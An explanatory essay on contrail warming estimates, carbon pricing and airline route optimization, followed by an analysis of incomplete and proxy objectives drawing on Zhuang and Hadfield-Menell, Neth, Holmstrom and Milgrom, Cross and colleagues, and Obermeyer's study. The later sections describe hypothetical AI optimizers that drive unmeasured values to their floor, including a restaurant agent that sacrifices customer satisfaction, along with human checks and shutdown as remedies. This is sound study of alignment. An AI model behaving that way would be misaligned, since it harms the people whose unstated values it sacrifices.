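A kilogram of CO2 has the same effect wherever a plane emits it, but the effect of a contrail depends on the place, the hour and the weather. An analysis of recorded weather and actual flight paths suggests that 2% of flights cause 80% of contrail warming. Nobody can identify those flights when a traveller books, because forecasts cannot predict an individual flight's contrails more than 24 hours ahead.

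Even the global average of contrail warming is uncertain. It can be expressed as a contrail multiplier, which is contrail warming divided by the warming from CO2. Travel Impact Model's *Update on communicating contrail impacts* (2025) collects several estimates. A 2021 assessment led by David Lee of Manchester Metropolitan University implies a multiplier of 0.63 for 2018. A later series of estimates, based on simulations of individual contrails, gives 0.33 for 2019, 0.28 for 2020 and 0.29 for 2021. Another study implies 0.19 for 2023.

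More flight data alone will not close this gap, because part of it comes from how climate models represent the atmosphere. *Impact of host climate model on contrail cirrus effective radiative forcing estimates* (2025) put the same contrail calculation into a second climate model. Contrails covered two to three times as much of the sky in the second model as in the first, because the two differ in background humidity. Where contrails form also matters. Seelig, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the radiative forcing of contrails embedded in cirrus clouds*, cite a 2025 paper by Petzold and colleagues that concludes that most long-lived contrails form inside existing cirrus clouds, where their effect on the climate is uncertain.

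The Travel Impact Model estimates contrail warming from past averages because the weather on the day of the flight cannot be known in advance. It draws the shortest path between the two airports and looks up, for each point along it, how much heat a contrail would typically trap for that latitude, season and local time. It multiplies this by the probability that a lasting contrail forms in that region, adds up the results and divides the total by the warming from the flight's CO2 to get a multiplier. A flight is rated low if its multiplier is below 0.2, medium if it is between 0.2 and 1, and high if it is above 1.

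A 2025 revision changed these estimates considerably. The earlier version used a 4.95% probability of a lasting contrail everywhere and scaled the results up by a calibration factor to match Lee's assessment. The new version uses regional probabilities and drops the factor, for which the team found no adequate support in published research. The global average multiplier fell from 0.59 to 0.24. The share of flights in the low category rose from 33% to 66%, and the share in the high category fell from 26% to 4%.

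The estimates for some routes changed much more than others. Between Frankfurt and London, where lasting contrails are more common than the old constant implied, the share of summer flights in the high category fell only from about 20% to about 10%. Between Delhi and Bangkok, the highest multiplier dropped from around 1.5 to 0.22. The new average is still within the uncertainty range of Lee's assessment, so the revision does not show that the earlier figure was wrong.

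The new version is better at separating harmful flights from harmless ones. In the old version, the worst 20% of contrail kilometres caused 43% of contrail warming. In the new version they cause 53%, compared with 73% in the analysis with recorded weather. If the warming were spread evenly, the figure would be 20%.

### One unit for hours and centuries

Contrails last for hours and CO2 for centuries, so comparing them requires a period over which to add up their effects. The Travel Impact Model uses 100 years. Its contrail multiplier is

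multiplier = 0.42 × E / (A × s × S × m)

where E is the heat that the flight's contrails trap, in joules, and m is the mass of its CO2 in kilograms. A is the warming effect of one kilogram of CO2 per square metre, added up over 100 years, s is the number of seconds in a year and S is the surface area of the Earth. With the model's value for A, one kilogram of CO2 traps about 1.4 billion joules over the century. The factor 0.42 reflects a model result that heat from contrails warms the surface less than the same amount of heat from CO2, mainly because contrails reduce natural cirrus cloud.

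If the period is shorter, E stays the same, because a contrail's entire effect occurs within a day. The CO2 total in the denominator shrinks, so the multiplier rises. A CO2 emission has its strongest warming effect in the early years, because the gas slowly leaves the air, so the first 20 years account for more than a fifth of the effect over 100. Changing from 100 years to 20 therefore multiplies the figure by less than five, and the average of 0.24 would become less than 1.2.

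No experiment can determine the right period, because the choice depends on how much warming in the next two decades matters compared with later warming. GreenAir News reports that a European expert group, which Lee helped lead, lists the unclear time horizon among the obstacles to reducing these effects and notes its ethical implications.

The choice of measure explains some conflicting claims about aviation. *Decision-making strategies implemented in SolFinder 1.0 to identify eco-efficient aircraft trajectories*, by Castino, Yin and colleagues, cites Lee's assessment that non-CO2 effects account for about two thirds of the sector's net effect on the planet's energy balance. That figure describes the heat trapped at one moment by recent contrails and by all the CO2 that past flights have left in the air. Google cites the same assessment but counts warming over 100 years, which puts the contrails'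 share at about a third. Tripling the flights' carbon figure, as the fourth cost function does, fits the first measure. A lower factor is probably better for a traveller estimating the effect of one more flight over the next century.

Official methods also differ on whether to include non-CO2 effects. Allekotte and colleagues recommend including them, and the UK government suggests multiplying CO2 by 1.7. The International Civil Aviation Organization's calculator leaves them out. ISO 14083, the international standard for transport emissions, neither requires nor forbids them. For a long-haul economy passenger, the German paper gives 186 grams per kilometre, or about 1,740 kg from Zurich to San Francisco. That is three times the Travel Impact Model's 573 kg. The German figure also averages over many aircraft, so contrails and nitrogen oxides explain only part of the difference.

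### Google's removal of contrails in 2022

Google's displayed figures included contrails until July 2022, when the company removed them. The BBC reported the change in August after learning of a note on GitHub, which hosts the model's documentation. Google's change log describes version 1.5.0 as "provisionally removing contrails effects" from the estimates. The version kept the label "CO2e" for future compatibility, so for a time the label was broader than what the figures covered.

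The change log does not give the size of the reduction. National Observer (2022) reported that the emissions shown for a given trip fell by half. The BBC cited experts who thought the new figures represented just over half of a flight's real climate impact, and Lee told the BBC that they significantly understated it.

Google replied that it prioritized accurate estimates for individual flights and wanted to account for time of day and region before restoring contrails. This concern is reasonable because, if a few flights cause most of the warming, a flat multiplier is too high for most flights and much too low for the rest. But leaving contrails out treats their effect as zero, which is too low on average.

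The effect of removing the multiplier depends on the options being compared. A flat multiplier raises every flight's figure in the same proportion, so removing it does not change which flight has the lowest emissions. Removing it does make flying look better compared with the train. It also halves the apparent emissions saving from choosing a cleaner flight, so a traveller willing to pay a certain amount per tonne saved will accept a smaller fare increase.

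Google Flights has since brought contrails back as a separate label in the flight details, but its main figure still excludes them. Mukhopadhaya advises travellers to compare greenhouse gases first and to use the contrail label only as a tiebreaker, because fuel burn is much more certain.

One of his examples casts doubt on this rule. Two itineraries from São Paulo to Sydney emit 864 and 848 kg. For trips with several legs, the model's documentation gives a multiplier of 0.1 for a low label, 0.6 for a medium one and 1.2 for a high one. The first itinerary has one medium leg and one low leg, so its contrails add 193 kg. The second has two medium legs, which add about 509 kg. Both itineraries count as medium overall, so he recommends the second because it emits 16 kg less. With contrails included, however, the first comes to 1,057 kg and the second to 1,357 kg. The rule therefore favours a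 saving of 16 kg, which is well within the error of the fuel estimate, over an expected saving of 300 kg. Any single flight may turn out otherwise, but the averages matter if thousands of travellers follow the rule.

Adding up can go wrong too, because the labels are so broad. Mukhopadhaya also compares two flights from Delhi to Bangkok, one with 214 kg and a low label and one with 183 kg and a medium label. The standard multipliers for these labels give totals of 235 and 293 kg, so the first flight looks better. But no summer flight on this route has a multiplier above 0.22, so in summer the second flight's total is at most 223 kg, and his advice to take it may well be right. Like comfort grades, the labels only rank flights. The model calculates a multiplier for each flight before sorting it into a category, so showing that number would avoid the problem, though it might look more precise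 than it is.

### What a tonne would have to cost

A cost function that includes both a trip's fare and its climate impact needs a price per tonne of CO2. Economists usually use the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm one more tonne causes for as long as it affects the climate. Estimating it requires a forecast of the damage, a price for each kind of damage, and a discount rate, which sets how much weight to give harm to later generations. Climate science can improve the forecast, but the discount rate and the price of a lost life or species also depend on ethical judgments, so estimates can differ widely even among people who agree about the physics.

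A traveller can partly avoid the problem by asking how high the price must be before the choice changes. Counting time at 10 euros an hour, the train costs 190 euros before any carbon charge and the direct flight costs 135. The train therefore starts 55 euros behind. On CO2 alone it saves 120 kg, so it becomes the better choice at 55 / 0.12, or about 458 euros a tonne. If non-CO2 effects multiply the flight's figure by k, the break-even price in euros a tonne is

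55,000 / (130k − 10)

| Treatment of the flight's other warming effects | k | Break-even price (euros a tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1 | 458 |
| Add average contrails, Travel Impact Model after its 2025 revision | 1.24 | 364 |
| Add average contrails, Travel Impact Model before the revision | 1.59 | 280 |
| Use the UK government's current multiplier | 1.7 | 261 |
| Use the UK government's 2022 multiplier | 1.9 | 232 |
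| Triple the figure | 3 | 145 |

At the 200 euros a tonne used in the four-trip example, the train is better only if k is above about 2.2. Of the factors in the table, only tripling is enough. A traveller can ignore the dispute about contrails if they are sure that a tonne costs at least 500 euros, because the train is then better in every row, or less than 100 euros, because it is then worse in every row. Between 145 and 458 euros, the choice depends on which treatment is right.

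The choice between the two flights also depends on the price of carbon. The one-stop flight emits 80 kg more CO2 than the direct one, but its lower fare slightly outweighs its longer journey time. If only CO2 is counted, the one-stop flight is therefore the better choice when carbon costs less than 62.50 euros a tonne. Tripling both flights' emissions figures lowers that threshold to about 21 euros.

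### What stays outside the figure

The Travel Impact Model covers only the flight. A full account under ISO 14083 would add the drive to the airport, the airports' energy use and the train at the other end. These items are missing only because they fall outside the model's scope, and anyone can add them in the same unit.

CO2-equivalent measures only warming, so it leaves out noise and habitat loss. A night flight that wakes people under its path can have the same CO2-equivalent figure as an afternoon flight that disturbs nobody, and a runway built over a wetland destroys the same habitat however fuel-efficient the planes that use it are. Changing the time horizon or the contrail multiplier would not add these effects to the figure. A cost function could include them only as separate quantities, each with its own measure and weight.

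### Travellers who see the emissions

Sanguinetti and Amenta's *Nudging consumers toward greener air travel by adding carbon to the equation* (2021) tested whether people would pay for lower emissions if a flight search displayed them prominently. In the summer of 2019, 447 staff and graduate students at the University of California, Davis, completed a survey in which they imagined business trips to Washington, DC, and London. They repeatedly chose between two flights that differed in fare, emissions, layovers and departure airport, and the cleanest was labeled "Greenest Flight".

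The choices implied that participants would pay around $200 for each ton of CO2-equivalent saved. An earlier study with participants from outside the university found $192. Both figures are about ten times what people typically pay for carbon offsets, separate purchases that fund emission cuts elsewhere. Flying nonstop saved 446 pounds of emissions on an average London trip, which at around $200 per ton comes to a little over $40 on a fare of about $1,135.

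These amounts may overstate what people would pay in practice. Both studies asked about hypothetical flights, so their agreement does not remove this doubt. The Davis participants also knew that the university would pay for the ticket, and the display drew attention to emissions in a way that few booking sites do. The amounts measure what people would pay to avoid a ton of CO2, not the damage it does to the climate.

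Sanguinetti and Amenta also estimated that if the university adopted such a search tool, annual emissions would fall by 79 tons and spending on fares by $56,000. The saving comes mainly from medium-distance trips, for which more employees would travel to San Francisco for a cheaper nonstop flight instead of taking a connecting flight from nearby Sacramento. Much of the benefit therefore requires no extra spending, although it does require a longer journey to the airport.

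There is less evidence for CNRS News's claim that optimized air fares drew travellers away from lower-carbon transport. The mechanism is plausible, but the article cites no study or data for it and does not mention rail specifically. The BBC reports that aviation's emissions have risen by 50% since 2000. This is consistent with the claim, but it does not show how many of the new passengers would otherwise have taken a train rather than stayed at home, or how much of the rise is due to pricing algorithms rather than cheaper aircraft or new routes. A better test would compare rail traffic on routes where airlines introduced optimized fares at different times.

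### Airlines that put contrails into the cost function

Airlines already use optimization to plan routes, so adding contrails requires only one more term in the cost function. Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, tested this with American Airlines on night flights from the United States to Europe. For 17 weeks in early 2025, they randomly assigned up to 28 city pairs to a treatment or a control group, redrawing the groups every two or three weeks. The comparison included only flights with forecast contrail warming of at least 10 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

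When one of these flights was in the treatment group, the planning software produced a second plan that charged 50 dollars a tonne for contrails. A flight at the 10-tonne threshold therefore carried a penalty of 500 dollars, roughly the price of a tonne of fuel. Dispatchers, who plan the airline's flights, saw both plans and could choose either. Afterwards, a program matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

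Across all 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group, contrails formed over 11.6% less of the distance flown than in the control group. Dispatchers released the contrail plan for only about 15% of these flights, and in interviews they gave reasons including workload, turbulence and the limits of the software. For the 112 flights that followed the plan as intended, the reduction was 62%. Fuel use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

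The 11.6% comes from the randomized comparison, so it is the safer estimate of what the trial achieved. The 62% applies to flights whose crews followed the plan, but dispatchers chose those flights and may have picked ones on which avoidance was easy. The 11.6% also seems slightly high. If the released plans had all cut contrails by 62% and those flights were otherwise typical, the reduction for the whole group would have been about 9.5%. Chance could easily explain the gap, and so could dispatchers choosing flights that were especially likely to form contrails.

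The trial also shows how the limits of measurement can shape an objective function. The satellite could not reliably observe contrails over the eastern Atlantic, and Sankar and colleagues did not want to avoid contrails where they could not check the result, so they set the contrail forecast to zero east of 30 degrees west, roughly the middle of the ocean. The objective function therefore penalized a contrail off Newfoundland but not the same contrail off Ireland. This was sensible in an experiment, but a permanent system with the same gap could move contrails eastwards and count the change as an improvement.

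The study's main result is measured in kilometres of visible contrail because models of the warming from individual contrails are not yet well validated. The forecast gave more weight to contrails likely to last through the night, to reduce the risk of preventing contrails that have a cooling effect. Contrail warming fell by an estimated 69% for the flights that followed the plan, based on modelling.

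Other trials offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 2025, the French airline Amelia and the technology company Thales changed the plans of 59 out of 6,400 flights, choosing those with the greatest expected effect. They estimate that this avoided 2,000 to 2,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for 0.1% more fuel. Cathay Pacific and Google changed altitudes on more than 80 flights and estimate a 40% cut in contrail warming, according to The Next Web's *Cathay Pacific and Google partner on AI contrail avoidance for ultra-long-haul flights*. These estimates of climate benefit depend on the same uncertain models as the contrail multiplier. In August 2026, Google and British partners announced Operation Blue Skies, which SiliconANGLE's *Google partners with the aviation industry to prevent climate-warming contrails with AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to apply the approach across an entire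 oceanic airspace.

Regulators have moved more slowly towards pricing non-CO2 effects. Allekotte and colleagues note that the European Union's emissions trading rules have required airlines to report these effects for each flight since 2025. The reports could eventually provide the data for a charge, but reporting alone does not change a route planner's cost function.

Castino and colleagues tried to do without a price per tonne. Their program, SolFinder, works with a flight simulator that scores each possible path on operating cost and climate impact. The operating cost is 75 cents per second of flight plus 51 cents per kilogram of fuel. The climate score is the average temperature change over 20 years from the flight's CO2, water vapour, nitrogen oxides and contrails. Combining the two scores would require a conversion factor, which Castino and colleagues found hard to set because a suitable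 factor varies greatly between flights and days.

The simulator looks for Pareto-optimal paths, on which neither score can improve without making the other worse. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates. SolFinder then ranks the paths by how far they fall short of the best cost and the best climate score available. In an illustration with a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on climate, it first shortlists paths that cost little more than the cheapest one, then picks the shortlisted path with the lowest climate impact. Castino and colleagues apply the method to 100 simulated night flights over Europe. The method needs no price per tonne, but the weights serve a similar purpose, because changing them can change which paths are shortlisted.

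## What happens to a value that the objective leaves out?

Unless an airline's planning software includes a penalty for contrails, it will choose routes that save a little fuel no matter how much contrail warming they cause. The same can happen to any omitted attribute that competes with a counted one for money, time or space. An optimizer reduces such an attribute bit by bit, because each reduction makes room for more of what the objective counts. Sometimes the people harmed had no say in the objective, but the mechanism is the same when one person chooses the objective and lives with the result.

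### A budget of 100 hours

Suppose a school divides 100 teaching hours between basic skills (a hours) and open-ended reasoning (b hours). The target value is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either one helps less than the hour before. The school can test basic skills but not reasoning, so its objective includes only a. A program starts at a = 20 and increases a in steps.

| Basic skills (a) | Reasoning (b) | Target value |
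|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Optimizing the objective first raises the target value and then lowers it. At the start, moving an hour from reasoning to basic skills adds about 0.11 to the target value through basic skills and subtracts about 0.06 through lost reasoning. At 50 hours each, the gain and the loss are equal, and the target value peaks at 14.1. Moving the last hour adds 0.05 and subtracts 1. More than half of the fall from 14.1 to 10 comes in the last six hours. The objective rises by exactly one with every hour moved, so it doesn't show when the target value starts to fall.

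Early success is therefore weak evidence that an objective is adequate. If the school tried ten extra hours of basic skills and could judge the result by everything it cares about, it would find an improvement from 13.4 to 13.8, but a program that kept optimizing the same formula would still end at 10.

### The general model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) extends this pattern to any number of attributes. A person cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a "robot" (the paper's word for any AI system) about only J of them, where J < L. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. The target value U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

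The attributes share a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's objective can be any continuous function that depends only on the J mentioned attributes and rises with each. In the school example, L is 2, J is 1, C is a + b − 100, and both minimums are zero.

The model assumes only that the robot's search stays within the constraint and eventually pushes the robot's objective as high as the constraint allows. The results therefore apply to clever and crude search methods alike.

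By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, which would reduce C and leave room to raise a mentioned attribute slightly. The objective counts only the mentioned attributes, so the score would rise, and the state would not be final. In the school, as long as one minute of reasoning is left on the timetable, the program can improve its score by giving that minute to basic skills.

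The proof does not use U, so an attribute that people value highly ends at its floor just as surely as one they barely notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this result may be harmless, since the best state might also have the unmentioned attributes at their floors.

### When the loss has no limit

The school can lose at most 4.1 points compared with its best timetable, because teaching hours cannot go below zero. An unlimited loss requires an attribute that can get arbitrarily bad. Theorem 2 in the paper gives the exact condition. For every level u of the target value, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here that means the set includes its boundary, and moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

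If this holds for every u, then for any objective that omits an attribute, the robot is guaranteed to eventually reduce the target value to u or lower if that attribute's floor is low enough. Since u can be any number, the possible loss has no limit. Conversely, if the condition fails for some u, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test, based on what they call sensitivity:

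sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the extra target value people get from giving attribute i a little more of the shared room. For basic skills in the school, it is 1/(2√a). The compactness condition holds if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute always takes up at least some fixed positive amount of room, and every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as the attribute grows. Each further gain in the mentioned attributes then adds less and less value, while each further cut elsewhere loses at least as much value as the one before.

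In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example without diminishing returns. Two attributes share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and the target value is x + 2y. An objective that counts only y pushes x to its minimum, which also maximizes the target value, because a unit of y is always worth two units of x. Omission is still not safe in general, because if the objective counted only x, each unit moved from y to x would lower the target value by one, until y reached its minimum.

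### The simulated recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a simulated site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the target value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The site starts with a random or chronological ranking, so diversity and well-being are high.

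Because community well-being is extremely hard to measure and ad revenue is easy, the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective. As the program optimizes this objective, the site's overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeat the simulation with every possible pair of attributes, and each pair eventually leaves the site worse off than it was at the start.

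The best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective is ad revenue plus engagement quality, the program ends with about 7.1 for each of these and nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. The example does not seem to meet the conditions for unlimited loss, although the paper presents it as one that does. Because the constraint adds up squares, pushing diversity below zero would leave less room for ad revenue and engagement quality, so the program stops at zero. The simulation is good evidence that the turning point can occur with several attributes, but it does not demonstrate an unlimited loss, and its formulas are assumptions rather than estimates from a real site.

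### Floors and starting points

Neth objects that the theorem on unlimited loss holds only if floors are low enough, and real floors may not be. Suppose a rule requires the school to teach at least 30 hours of reasoning. The program then stops at 70 hours of basic skills, with a target value of 13.8, up from 13.4 at the start. The school can enforce this rule by counting the hours of reasoning, without knowing what they are worth. But if the rule required only 10 hours, the school would end up worse off than it started.

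The effect of optimizing also depends on the starting point. A school that teaches 16 hours of each subject and leaves 68 hours unused has a target value of 8. Optimizing basic skills alone produces the same final timetable as in the earlier case, but here it raises the target value to 10.

Neth also thinks the compactness condition excludes too much. No target value with a lower limit can satisfy it, yet an incomplete objective can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces it with two conditions:

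- Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best by the target value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimizing the incomplete objective then cannot lead to the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimization then ends with a worse state than it began with.

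The school that starts with 20 hours of basic skills meets both conditions. Its best timetable includes 50 hours of reasoning, and no timetable without reasoning is worth more than 10. The school with unused hours meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance.

These conditions are easier to apply than compactness because they do not require numbers for the target value. For Actual Balance, people only need to judge whether they prefer the current state to every state in which the omitted attribute is as bad as it can be. Neth's argument still concerns only where the process ends, not how soon the harm begins, which depends on the path the optimizer takes.

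### Attributes that do not compete

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that attributes conflict, so that lowering an omitted one always allows a counted one to increase. But some omitted attributes improve along with the counted ones. An airline that minimizes fuel also reduces its CO2 emissions, even if its cost function leaves out CO2. Other omitted attributes are unrelated to anything in the objective, so whether the optimizer damages or preserves them depends on chance.

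The pattern can also fail when there are few options, because the optimizer cannot trade small amounts of one attribute for another. In the four-trip example, the search by price left out both carbon and time, and the cheapest trip had the highest carbon emissions but was not the slowest. With thousands of itineraries, the search would have had many more chances to trade extra hours for a slightly lower fare.

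### Leaving the rest of the world as it is

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Its objective is the target value with those attributes fixed at their starting levels. As long as the robot keeps them there, the objective equals the target value, so any gain in the objective is an equal gain in the target value.

The remedy can also prevent useful changes. The school uses all its hours, so holding reasoning at 80 keeps basic skills at 20 and rules out the improvement at 50. A robot of this kind can only use unused resources or trade the attributes in its objective against one another, as when the recommender gives up some ad revenue for better engagement.

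A more serious difficulty is that the robot would have to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. Earlier researchers tried to avoid this by penalizing change in general. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed subtracting a large penalty for impact. They would measure impact by how far the likely states of the world differ from those that would have occurred if the AI system had not existed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later compared several impact penalties in small simulated environments. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that a robust impact penalty will remain hard to build.

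The form and size of the penalty also matter. Suppose the school's program subtracts λ points for every hour by which reasoning departs from its original 80. If λ is less than 1, moving an hour to basic skills still raises the score after the penalty, so the program assigns all 100 hours to basic skills. If λ is more than 1, it moves no hours. No value of λ makes 50 hours of reasoning the single best choice. A penalty equal to the square of the change divided by 60 would, but only someone who already knew the right balance would know to choose 60.

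### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This does not help in the worst case, because between two checks a robot could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. Switching the robot off at once is the only choice guaranteed to avoid a loss, but it gains nothing.

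Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as its gains require. The person should then mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. They prove that, for small enough changes, any gain in this objective is also a gain in the target value. In the school, basic skills start with a sensitivity of 0.11 and reasoning with 0.06, so the objective should count basic skills. At 50 hours, the two sensitivities are equal and the program should stop. If it overshoots to 80 hours, the objective should switch to reasoning. The program must also work slowly enough for the person to notice and respond.

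This process reliably improves on the starting point but may stop before reaching the best state. To reach it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine their two remedies. The objective at each step includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one for the other while holding everything else fixed. If returns diminish smoothly, the combined process converges to the best state.

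Neth raises a strong objection to this. To know which attributes are most sensitive, a person must know how much each one currently contributes to the target value. But people usually leave attributes out because those contributions are hard to measure, and someone who could measure them all would have little need for an incomplete objective.

He suggests a more modest rule, which requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse overall. When things get worse, they stop and look for a better objective. The school would stop soon after 50 hours. The rule doesn't guarantee improvement, because the target value may start to fall immediately. It also works badly when harm appears late. If weak reasoning becomes visible only when students reach university, the school could spend years at 100 hours of basic skills before anyone had a reason to stop.

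### Employees who divide their own effort

Economists studied the same problem in pay schemes long before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied it to AI. An employee who earns a bonus for measured output has a reason to put less effort into everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills that the tests measured.

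In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The school observes only a test result, x = t₁ + error, and pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of x. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. C₁₂ measures how much the teacher's cost of more effort on one task rises with effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly that cost rises with effort on the same task. The denominator lowers the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r), because errors in the test make the teacher's income uncertain.

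With a perfectly accurate test, the denominator is 1. Suppose that B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8.

| How the two tasks interact | C₁₂/C₂₂ | Best bonus rate |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on one makes the other easier | −0.5 | 14 |
| No interaction | 0 | 10 |
| Effort on one makes the other harder | 0.5 | 6 |

When the tasks compete, the bonus should be smaller the more valuable the unmeasured task is. If B₂ were 30 in the last row, the formula would give −5, a penalty for good test results. Teachers could avoid this penalty by letting results slip, which would take no effort, so the best practical rate would be zero. A better test of basic skills would not change this, because the numerator does not depend on the test's accuracy.

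Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best for a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the job is worthless without any of these unmeasured qualities, that the contractor can shift effort freely between them and speed, and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for speed then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. Under a fixed wage, the contractor does not mind how they divide their effort and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

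A fixed wage works because people will do some useful work without a bonus. A program has no such motivation, so removing its objective would not help. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on job design is easier to apply to programs. They recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one employee, with strong incentives, and the hardest to another. A school could fix the timetable at 50 hours for each subject and use a program only to plan the lessons in basic skills, so that the program could no longer take hours from reasoning.

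They also find that an employer should restrict outside activities most severely when performance in the job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to make personal calls, because the commission already rewards selling. An office worker on a fixed wage has no such reward, so banning personal calls may work better. The ban acts like a constraint in an optimization problem.

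Fast-food franchising fits the theory. Chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, franchisees can have strong incentives because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and would lose by running it down for quick sales.

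Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. This supports the idea that measurement shapes jobs, but doesn't show how. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employment may stop salespeople from neglecting customers' long-term goodwill, or may make it easier to stop them from selling other firms' products.

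### Including everything at the wrong rate

Adding the missing attributes to the objective does not always solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than the target value does. They call an objective "η-catastrophic" if enough optimization always brings the expected target value down to η or below, whatever the search method.

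Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes' possible levels are bounded, an η-catastrophic objective of this kind exists exactly when some Pareto-optimal state has a target value of η or less. For any Pareto-optimal state, however bad, they can construct an objective that rises with every attribute and has that state as its single best option.

One example is an AI agent that manages a restaurant's ingredient budget. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction, and it was trained to value both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but make customers less satisfied. Some objectives that increase with both meals served and satisfaction are still highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

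The same thing can happen in the school. The objective a + 0.9b includes both subjects and weights them almost equally. But moving an hour from reasoning to basic skills always adds 0.1, so the program moves every hour and reaches a target value of 10, the same as if the objective left reasoning out. The objective √a + 0.5√b gives reasoning a much lower relative weight, yet maximizing it allots 80 hours to basic skills and 20 to reasoning, for a target value of 13.4. The second objective does better here, despite its less accurate weights, because it includes diminishing returns.

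Including every attribute does provide some protection, because the optimizer must end at a Pareto-optimal state. It could reach the worst possible state only if that state were Pareto-optimal and did not Pareto-dominate any other. The school has no such state. Teaching only basic skills for 100 hours is bad, but it is better than teaching them for 50 hours and leaving the rest of the timetable empty. Cross and colleagues think situations with such a state are possible but not very natural.

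Cross and colleagues also examine objectives that are correct almost everywhere. At a railway junction, two trains can each go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn. People value the crash at 0 and the other three outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. An objective that matches those three values but gives the crash a 1 will lead a strong optimizer to cause the crash. If the number of outcomes is finite and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong value can always be enough to make an objective catastrophic. For a continuous range of outcomes, Cross and colleagues prove that an objective can be catastrophic no matter how rarely it differs noticeably from the target value.

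These theorems show that a catastrophic objective is possible, but not that a carefully trained system will usually end up with one. Cross and colleagues point out that the objective they construct for the continuous case is "not particularly natural", and that estimating the risk would require knowing which objectives a training process tends to produce. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a complete list of attributes, or a high rate of agreement, as a guarantee.

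## What happens when a measurable proxy stands in for the value?

Designers who cannot measure a value can leave it out of the objective or use a measurable proxy. Many health systems in the United States use software to select patients for care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and primary care doctors. The programs are meant for the patients with the greatest need, but need has no single precise measure. Insurance claims record exactly what each patient costs, so the software predicts future costs as a proxy for need.

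### Costs in place of needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs, objective and predictions, which outside researchers can rarely obtain. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without any information on race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and for the others above the 55th, their own doctor decided whether to enrol them.

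The score predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The score was a much less even measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

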